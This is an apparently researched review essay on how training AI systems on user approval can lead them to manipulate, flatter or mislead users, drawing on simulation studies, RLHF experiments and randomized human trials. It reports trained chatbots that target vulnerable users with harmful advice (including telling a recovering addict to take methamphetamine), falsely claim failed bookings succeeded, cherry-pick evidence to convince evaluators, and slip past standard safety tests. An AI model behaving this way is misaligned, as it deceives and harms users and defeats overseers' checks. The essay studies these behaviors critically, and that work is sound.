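Encouraging everyone is better for the chatbot only if more than half of its users are vulnerable. But a chatbot that can tell which users are vulnerable gains 5 points from each one it encourages and loses nothing on the others. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the gain averages only 0.1 points per conversation, but the best policy is the same as at 20%.

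The researchers tested one trained model on two versions of the same man, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take some methamphetamine. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it told him not to take any and offered to help him find alternatives.

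The chatbot can learn to target vulnerable users even when the notes don't mention gullibility. In one follow-up, vulnerable users differed from the rest only in liking red instead of blue, and the chatbot learned whom to encourage even faster than before, possibly because calling a user gullible had made it more careful at first. In another follow-up, nothing distinguished the two groups at the start, so the chatbot had to judge from the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half of the users in these follow-ups were vulnerable, so wrong guesses lowered the chatbot's approval less than they would have if only 2% were.

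The researchers also told one model to write its reasons before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, though training had never rewarded written reasons. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" but do not treat it as proof of intent, because the reasons a model writes before an answer may not be what produces the answer.

Commercial assistants increasingly keep the kind of notes that this targeting depends on. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested how such notes affect 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The researchers measured the rate of "inappropriate agreement", meaning that a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised this rate by 7 percentage points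 on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

These increases show that newer models already adjust how much they agree depending on who they seem to be addressing. Training on approval could strengthen that tendency. The increases aren't evidence that the models had learned to target vulnerable people, because the profiles and questions were synthetic and the study didn't train the models on approval.

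### Partial fixes

The safeguards Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing standard safety data into every round of training did little to reduce the harm, even when that data made up three quarters of the total. Using a stronger model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but no version of the filter worked in all of them.

The filter backfired in the booking setting. It stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filtering model let many of these conversations through, even though it had the information that users couldn't see the error. Users will eventually discover a false booking, but may never have a reason to check what the chatbot told them if they decided not to travel.

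Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original, which makes sense because it behaves badly only with users a general test doesn't include. The extra safety data improved the test scores but left the therapy replies about as harmful as before, so a developer relying on the scores would have thought the problem was solved.

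### What simulated users can show

The researchers chose settings in which users' feedback could be gamed. Their booking tool always fails, and people who take the risky action are always glad they did. They also wrote the prompts that made some users vulnerable, much as Carroll's earlier team wrote the rule that made some of a recommender's viewers easier to satisfy. The 2% is therefore the share of simulated users whom the researchers made vulnerable, not an estimate of how many real people are. The researchers say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not to measure how often it does.

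The design also made learning easier than it might be in real deployment. In three of the four settings, the model playing the user was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model the chatbot started from, so the chatbot may partly have learned what gets that model's approval. The researchers also had a score for every conversation, while Meta's users rarely left a heart. But similar behavior emerged when the researchers trained three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one small chatbot.

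The booking result depends least on unusual users, because even a sensible user can't see whether a tool call failed, and a rating given on the spot can't reflect what happens later at the theater.

The closest comparison with real users comes from Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on users' heart reactions. Their results were much milder: the chatbot said goodbye more often and sounded more cheerful. But its helpfulness score fell further as they gave hearts more weight, and its safety score fell too. Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores. Filtering those cases out of the data helped only slightly, and the team relied on a separate safety score instead.

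The milder results could be due to Meta's real users or to its training, which also rewarded helpfulness and safety, while the main simulations rewarded only the user's rating. They therefore don't show that real people are hard to mislead.

A cheerful tone may also do harm. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that tuning models to sound warmer increased their errors by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 when users had stated a belief. If training on hearts makes a chatbot warmer, it could also make it less accurate and leave users with more false beliefs, even though nobody rewarded a falsehood. This is only a hypothesis about Meta's chatbot, because the two teams trained their models differently.

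Other simulations suggest that the incentive isn't limited to private conversations. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences in three tasks, including sales and social media. It reports that small gains with the audience consistently came with sharp increases in deception, disinformation and harmful rhetoric. The finding broadly agrees with the earlier thumbs-up experiments, but it also relies on language models to stand in for people.

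### Convincing evaluators of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) provides the best-known early evidence involving real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train models on people's judgments through a reward model. In one task, a chatbot chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the story and three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to check a computer program.

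After the training, evaluators approved more of the chatbot's work, although it was hardly more accurate. On questions about stories, they accepted 65% of wrong answers in one version of the experiment, up from 41%. For incorrect programs, the acceptance rate rose by 18 percentage points. The chatbot had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run.

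Williams and colleagues said that these results with real people made their own simulations more credible. Carroll, who helped lead the simulations, has since helped show that this support is weaker than it looked. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the 2024 study. During training, the program had cut the stories so short that about 87% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the stories at all. A chatbot trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only learn to sound convincing.

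They then repeated one version of the story task with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. Wen's team had told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything either.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their experiments don't quite show that. When they kept the newer model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the change of model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have mattered. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they didn't retrain a model on the programming task, where the cuts affected only about a third of the problems.

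The critique undermines the claim that ordinary training produces models like the ones evaluators judged in 2024, but those evaluators did accept more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish paid evaluators' feedback from users' own feedback, two kinds that people often confuse. They doubt that the study shows much about paid evaluators, but they accept that training on users' feedback creates an incentive to mislead and has already done so in deployed products, as many believe happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

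### Where sycophancy comes from

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants were sycophantic, and that people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Many researchers concluded that training on human preferences was the main cause. But the evidence was mostly observational, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out, and didn't separate the learned reward from the algorithm that maximizes it.

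*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual explanation on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then imitates example conversations, and finally trains on preferences. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies just before and after the last stage.

| Kind of sycophancy | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
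|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the rate of sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but most of the sycophancy was there before this training. Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, the only model whose preference data looked more sycophantic than its example conversations by the team's internal measure. With only three models, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the effect depends on which preferences developers collect.

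Bhattacharjee and colleagues found similar variation in the preferences themselves. In three large collections of human judgments, the preferred reply was usually no more agreeable than the other one. When the two replies did differ in agreeableness, people favored the more agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third.

The gap widened in some cases where agreement was a mistake. Chatbot Arena is a site where people compare two models' answers to their own questions. When someone made an unjustified moral claim, its voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, very slightly favored the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters are much more like ordinary users giving a thumbs-up, so training on users' approval may produce more sycophancy than training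 on carefully collected judgments.

A weak preference can also grow during training. The same team trained a small Llama model using another language model as the judge, with grading instructions that emphasized either a value such as supportiveness or its opposite. After ten steps, the versions trained to emphasize the value showed 0.3 points more inappropriate agreement than those trained to emphasize its opposite. After a thousand steps, the gap was nearly 3 points and still growing. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, while randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. None of the grading instructions explicitly asked for sycophancy, though some defined support as validating the user's views.

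The results from the three open models don't rule out user approval as a cause of sycophancy, because none of those models was trained on feedback from its own users. Yang and colleagues note that many of the example conversations the models imitated were written by larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that the small models picked up by imitation may therefore have come from people's approval.

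## Randomized experiments with people

Researchers can't rerun a real person's year without the system, so they assign people at random to different systems and compare the groups. If $\bar y_A$ is the average preference of people who used system $A$ and $\bar y_B$ the average in a comparison group, then

$$\bar y_A-\bar y_B$$

estimates the average induced preference shift, with $B$ as the baseline. This works because only chance decided who joined which group. But the estimate applies to the group and not to any one person in it, and it depends heavily on what the comparison group did.

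### Ratings that follow the recommendation

Researchers studied how recommender systems affect people's preferences well before chatbots became popular. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments that tested whether the rating a recommender displays affects the rating people then give. In two of the experiments, people rated television programs immediately after watching them. Their ratings moved toward the displayed one, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

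The effect was linear, so a larger distortion in the displayed rating produced a proportionally larger distortion in people's own ratings. In a simple model, someone who would otherwise have given a program $r$ stars gives

$$r+k(p-r)$$

after seeing a prediction of $p$, where $k$ measures the strength of the anchor. With an invented $k$ of 0.2, a viewer who would have given three stars gives 3.4 after seeing a prediction of five. A service that inflated its predictions would therefore collect higher ratings, and those ratings would make its predictions look more accurate than they were.

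The viewers may have changed only their answers, or they may have liked the programs more. The effect depended on how reliable they thought the recommender was, so they weren't just repeating a number they had seen. They may have treated the prediction as evidence of quality, as people do with a critic's review. In later experiments, described in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical displays reduced the bias more than numerical ones, though no display removed it. They attribute part of the bias to the match between the scale of the display and the scale of the answer. That part seems to have raised ratings without changing how much people enjoyed the program.

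### Being told you were right

Users also rate a chatbot higher when it takes their side in a quarrel, and in this case their beliefs change too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict described on a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read either a GPT-4o reply that took the poster's side or a rewritten version that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 different people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had modified to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

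The table shows how much higher or lower the average answer was with sycophantic AI. Repair means apologizing, doing something to improve the situation, or changing one's own behavior.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
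| Trust in the AI's morality | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |

For people's own conflicts, the effect on feeling in the right was about one point on a seven-point scale, and the effect on willingness to repair was about half a point.

Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, the groups should have been in the right in those conflicts about equally often. They ended up a point apart, so at least one group misjudged its conflicts on average. Some people may still have been correct to feel surer of themselves, since no one knows who was in the right.

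In the imagined conflicts, people read either that they were right or that they were wrong, so the difference between the groups combines the effect of praise with the effect of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot hadn't made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This experiment measured different things from Cheng and colleagues' work, but its result suggests that some of the earlier effect may have come from the criticism.

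Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment when they published the work in *Science* under the same title. They told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from a person and the rest that it came from an AI. This made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. A flattering friend might therefore have the same influence, but friends don't flatter everyone. On average, 11 AI models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51% of cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

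### What shoppers chose and how satisfied they were

A chatbot can also change what people choose without making them any less satisfied with the choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book to receive from a large online catalog. They used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five recent models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsorship did not indicate that a book would suit anyone.

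The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
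| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who used a chatbot reported a better experience and more satisfaction than people who used the search page. But they were no more confident that their book suited them or likely to expect to read it. A company that judged the two by customer satisfaction would prefer the chatbot, even the version that redirected more than a third of its customers.

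Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued their books by offering them a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had produced genuine conviction. A simpler explanation is that a large catalog contains many books a reader would like about equally. If so, the chatbot changed what people chose without making them worse off, and a satisfaction score would not have shown a loss.

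The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each version where the chatbot promoted books, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. With the search page, it fell by only 1.2 points. Nobody had had time to read their book. Some people may have resented the manipulation, and others may have stopped believing the chatbot's praise. Just as many people changed their minds among those who had already seen the warning and labels, so learning that a book was sponsored probably wasn't the whole reason.

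The chatbots influenced people mostly by treating the unsponsored books unfairly, adding caveats or describing them briefly and flatly. They rarely lied. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot used these tactics more, though the researchers didn't assign the tactics at random. Alice's assistant relies on the same kind of omission when it mentions only her good health readings.

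### Asking for a human and getting an AI

Choosing whom to confide in matters more than choosing an e-book. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. They ran the experiment with GPT-4o and repeated it with Claude Opus 4.6. After exclusions, 944 people remained.

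Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Even among people who had originally wanted a human, those who had talked to an AI were more likely to say they would choose one next time.

Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. But their counts of participants' initial preferences suggest that most of the difference came from the people who talked to a human.

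| Conversation partner | Wanted an AI beforehand | Would choose an AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Another participant | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The share choosing AI rose by about 2 percentage points in the AI group and fell by about 17 in the human group. More people may have switched in each direction than the small net rise suggests, and the later question was worded slightly differently. Still, a five-minute chat with a stranger seems to have increased people's preference for strangers more than a chat with an AI increased their preference for AI. There was no group that had no conversation, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their answer anyway.

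The same experiments bear on whether a system would gain by changing its users' preferences. After talking with an AI, people who had wanted one rated the conversation more highly than people who had wanted a human, although another language model rated the AI's messages to the two groups as equally empathetic. So people who prefer AI give higher ratings for the same behavior, and a system maximizing real-time reward could exploit that kind of difference. But Shi and colleagues compared people who already had different preferences, so their results don't show that leading someone to prefer AI would raise that person's ratings.

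### A month of conversations

People answered those questions moments after their chat, so the shift might have faded by the next day. Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the trial, participants selected whom they would want to talk to about personal issues, and could select both a chatbot and a human.

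| Topic | Selected a chatbot | Selected a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for initial preferences, the odds of selecting a chatbot at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. For people who chose their own topics, the odds were 2.25 times as high as in the non-personal group, although under 10% of their conversations were about emotional support. The decline in selecting humans was significantly larger than in the non-personal group only for people assigned to personal topics. Shi and colleagues' summary, that preferences moved toward AI and away from humans only when conversations turned personal, therefore fits the move away from humans better than the move toward AI.

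Participants could select both a human and AI, so the rise in selecting AI did not require a decline in selecting humans. Some people who no longer selected a human may have switched to the "no preference" option.

The groups' different starting points are a reason for caution. Before the trial, 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group selected a chatbot. If the groups were of similar size, chance would rarely produce such a large difference. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analyzed only the 981 who met requirements such as completing enough daily tasks. People who disliked confiding in an AI may have been more likely to drop out if they had to do it every day. Adjusting for initial preferences helps, but it can't correct for every difference between the remaining groups.

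*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports other outcomes of the same trial, including loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, so it is not independent confirmation of the shift in preferences.

### Three weeks of agreement

ChatGPT behaved the same way toward everyone in the text version of that trial. To test whether sycophancy itself affects people, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreeing with the user could then do harm.

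Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This difference appeared early and persisted, but did not clearly grow.

People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-life social contact, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They reported spending no less time with others and did not feel significantly less understood by them. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this made people less satisfied with their friends. The data fit this explanation, but it is less certain than the difference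 in satisfaction because the researchers couldn't assign people to feel understood.

If the decline is real, a hedonist has a reason to object even though the chatbot made people feel good. These people saw their friends as much as the neutral group did but got slightly less satisfaction from it. A developer who measured only satisfaction with the chatbot would not detect the decline.

In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, unlabeled, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

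### Preference shift or learning

Someone who tries an AI and then wants to use it again may simply have learned that it is good. Suppose a person judges a possible confidant by how supportive they are and how little they judge people. The confidant's appeal is

$$w_s\hat s+w_n\hat n,$$

where $\hat s$ and $\hat n$ are the person's estimates of those two qualities and $w_s$ and $w_n$ are how much the person cares about them. Learning changes the estimates, while a deeper change in preferences changes the weights. Either can lead the person to choose the AI next time.

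Shi and colleagues found that, after five minutes with the AI, people rated it 1.07 points more supportive on a seven-point scale than they had expected, and 0.52 points less judgmental. People who had originally wanted a human now rated the AI as supportive as people who had wanted an AI had expected it to be. Those who talked to another participant found them 1.23 points less judgmental than expected, which would help explain why so many shifted toward humans. Beliefs about support and judgment also best predicted people's original choices. Learning could therefore account for much of the shift, although the researchers didn't test whether people also changed how much weight they gave these qualities.

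Learning can also explain why conversation topics mattered in the 28-day trial. People who spent a month discussing non-personal subjects learned little about what it is like to confide in ChatGPT, and their preferences barely changed.

But what people learn may be false. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people called the sycophantic AI objective or fair about as often as they did the other AI. Someone who returns to an adviser because it seems objective is mistaken about it if it would have agreed with almost anything they said. This mistake is more like Alice's false belief about her health than Marta's discovery of opera.

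If people want an AI because they have learned that it is good, they should also stop wanting it when they no longer find it good. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether liking an AI and wanting it can diverge. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking," meaning that it expressed emotion, claimed to have experiences of its own and took a personal interest in the user. The 2,028 participants, all British adults, each talked to one of five versions of the model every weekday for four weeks.

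At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions designed to avoid relationships, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking versions ended the month 5.83 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. They also reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew during the month. In a separate study, a single conversation had no clear effect on people's interest in companionship a month later.

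Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting that persists while liking declines, which would be hard to explain as learning. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears, because liking declined relative to the first session, while the 5.83 points are a difference between groups. At the end of the month, people still found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the alternative, so their greater interest in companionship could reflect what they had learned. The rise in sadness also came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

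The researchers also found that 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they describe as a sign of dependency. But wanting rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% would show this pattern by chance, more than the 23% observed. For most people, liking and wanting rose or fell together.

Comparing the randomized groups gives better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. The figure was one in 11 when relationship-seeking AI used for emotional conversations was compared with relationship-avoiding AI used to discuss politics. This suggests that something besides learning affects a minority of users, though four weeks is too short to show whether they became dependent in any serious sense.

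A more direct test would accurately tell one group how satisfying other people found an AI, without letting them use it. If their preferences changed as much as users' preferences did, learning would be enough to explain the change. If only the users' preferences changed, that would suggest attachment or habit, or that people can't learn some things about a conversation without having it.

### Small effects and self-reports

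Most of the effects are small. Ibrahim and colleagues report the 0.37-point difference as $d=0.19$, where $d$ is the difference divided by the typical spread of people's scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic group would lean further toward the chatbot than a random person from the neutral group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference in social satisfaction was about the same size.

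Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such effects could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. That is possible, but the total depends on whether the effects keep growing, level off or disappear when people stop, which can't be determined from a trial lasting a few weeks. The average effect can also be small even if the effect on a few people is large. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for larger effects among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice, and found none.

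The trials also rely heavily on what people say about themselves. Someone who tells a researcher they would rather confide in an AI may still call a friend that evening, and someone who says they won't apologize may apologize a week later. The result for social satisfaction is also hard to interpret, because people with a new standard in mind might rate the same evening with friends lower without having enjoyed it any less.

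Kirk and colleagues also ran a small test of behavior, letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI at the end of the month. The 44% who did were much sadder about parting than the rest. But on average, the relationship-seeking versions didn't receive significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones. The book experiment had a stronger measure because people gave up either a real book or a real dollar. Experiments on live social media feeds can also record what people do, but they usually test feeds instead of conversations.

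### Systems that followed instructions

In most of these trials, researchers determined the AI's behavior. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote instructions for the sycophantic chatbot, and Salvi and colleagues told their AI to promote particular books. In Shi and colleagues' short experiments, the AI had instructions to be a supportive, empathetic listener. Kirk and colleagues changed their model's internal activity directly. None of these systems learned from participants' ratings that influencing people would be rewarded.

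The trials therefore show how certain behavior affects people, but not whether training on satisfaction would produce that behavior. For sycophancy, the evidence on training comes from the experiments with language models. The researchers checked that some of the behavior was realistic. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and Kirk and colleagues found that a typical model released in 2025 was moderately relationship-seeking. The 28-day trial comes closest to ordinary use because participants used ChatGPT. But they all used the same product, so the trial can't show which part of ChatGPT's training, if any, was responsible.

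The trials do provide missing evidence about the incentive by measuring how people's approval responds to an AI's behavior. People rated the quality of sycophantic answers higher, and slightly more than half chose the sycophantic chatbot over two others. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately relationship-seeking AI appealed to people more than the coldest or warmest versions, so training on approval would favor friendlier behavior only up to a point.

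That point depends on when developers collect the ratings. A company that used ratings from only the first conversation would overestimate how much its users like a relationship-seeking chatbot. Later ratings would correct some of that error. But if the company also treated continued use as success, tracking users for longer would lead it to count their increased interest in AI companionship as success too, whether that interest came from learning or from attachment.

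## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies have trained recommenders and chatbots on clicks, watch time and thumbs-ups, and released them to hundreds of millions of people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell claims that some of these systems have succeeded by changing their users. There is fairly good evidence that one social media feed changed people's opinions, but much less evidence that any system changes opinions because changed users are easier to please.

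### Russell's claim about recommenders

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that an algorithm trained to maximize clicks learns to change people's preferences to make them more predictable, because it can get more clicks from predictable people. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists "the resurgence of fascism" among the consequences.

A hypothetical example shows why a recommender could benefit from predictable users. Suppose a moderate reader clicks on 30% of political articles from either side, while a partisan clicks on 60% of articles from their own side and none from the other. Given an even mix, both click on 30%. But a recommender that knows the partisan's side can show only articles from that side and double the partisan's clicks, while no mix will get more than 30% from the moderate. It would therefore get more clicks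 by turning moderates into partisans.

In a forum post titled *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change them, but asked for evidence that this was already happening. Making a person more predictable is hard, and any gain would probably be tiny compared with random noise and with the clicks available from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes preferences from information. For example, someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may watch its later videos simply because they now know it exists.

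A simpler explanation, from the commenter reallyeli, is that people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them. This may make them more extreme, but the algorithm would have picked the same content even if the content had no effect on them. Another commenter thought it didn't matter whether an algorithm radicalizes people "intentionally" if changing them is a good way to raise its score.

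The difference matters to a developer because rewarding the algorithm only for immediate clicks should help if Russell is right, but would change little if reallyeli is.

The replies did not settle the dispute. One respondent pointed out that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications, a method that can take later clicks into account. So at least one company had tried the kind of training that worries Russell, but nobody produced measurements showing that it had changed users. Carroll, Russell and colleagues later showed that recommenders could learn to shift preferences, but only those of simulated users.

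In a comment under the post, zdgroff proposed an experiment on real people. Researchers would expose one group to a recommender and keep it from another, then place both in the same environment and see whether the first group had become more predictable. The main experiments on live feeds published since then measured political attitudes instead of predictability.

### Switching a feed's algorithm off

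*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The researchers assigned some consenting users to a reverse chronological feed and left others with the usual algorithmic feed.

Guess and colleagues found that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

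Related experiments from the same collaboration with Meta also found no effect on attitudes. One reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, and another reduced reshared posts, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* Research on YouTube has focused more on what people see and has found little evidence that its algorithm puts them in filter bubbles.

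*Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023) concludes that the Meta results show the limits of changing news-feed algorithms to depolarize people. The experiments tested this by removing the algorithm for people who had already been using it, often for years. They would have produced the same results if the algorithm had changed those people's opinions long before and the changes had lasted.

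The chronological feed is also an odd baseline, because it contained more untrustworthy content than the feed it replaced. The two feeds could have influenced people in different ways and still left the average attitude unchanged.

### Switching it on

A later experiment tested switching between feeds in both directions. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which was the default. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users through a survey company, without X's involvement, randomly assigned them to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

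Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for people with a chronological feed, compared with similar people who left it off, and the effect of switching it off for people with an algorithmic feed. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

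| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

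The effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, except for the increase in following activists. None of the effects of switching it off is statistically significant.

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group that switched would have about a 53% chance of being more conservative than a random person from the group that didn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Switching the algorithm off moved people 0.02 standard deviations, also in a conservative direction, so it did not undo the shift.

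Gauthier and colleagues trace this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organizations. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Some users then followed the conservative activists they found there. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't.

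A person who returns to a chronological feed still follows the accounts the algorithm led them to follow, so part of its influence remains. This could explain the null results at Meta. But it doesn't show that Meta's algorithms had changed anyone, because the earlier experiments would also have found no effect if the algorithms had none.

Differences between the two groups of X users could also explain the asymmetry. Those with a chronological feed had opted out of the default, and they were on average slightly older and more educated. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But people who want control over their feeds may also react differently to political posts, which the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out.

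### What changed in the users of X

Switching the algorithm on did not significantly change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than the experiment's several weeks.

The algorithm increased people's use of X but had no significant effect on their life satisfaction. A company that treated use as a sign of satisfaction would have counted the algorithm as a success, but a hedonist would question that conclusion.

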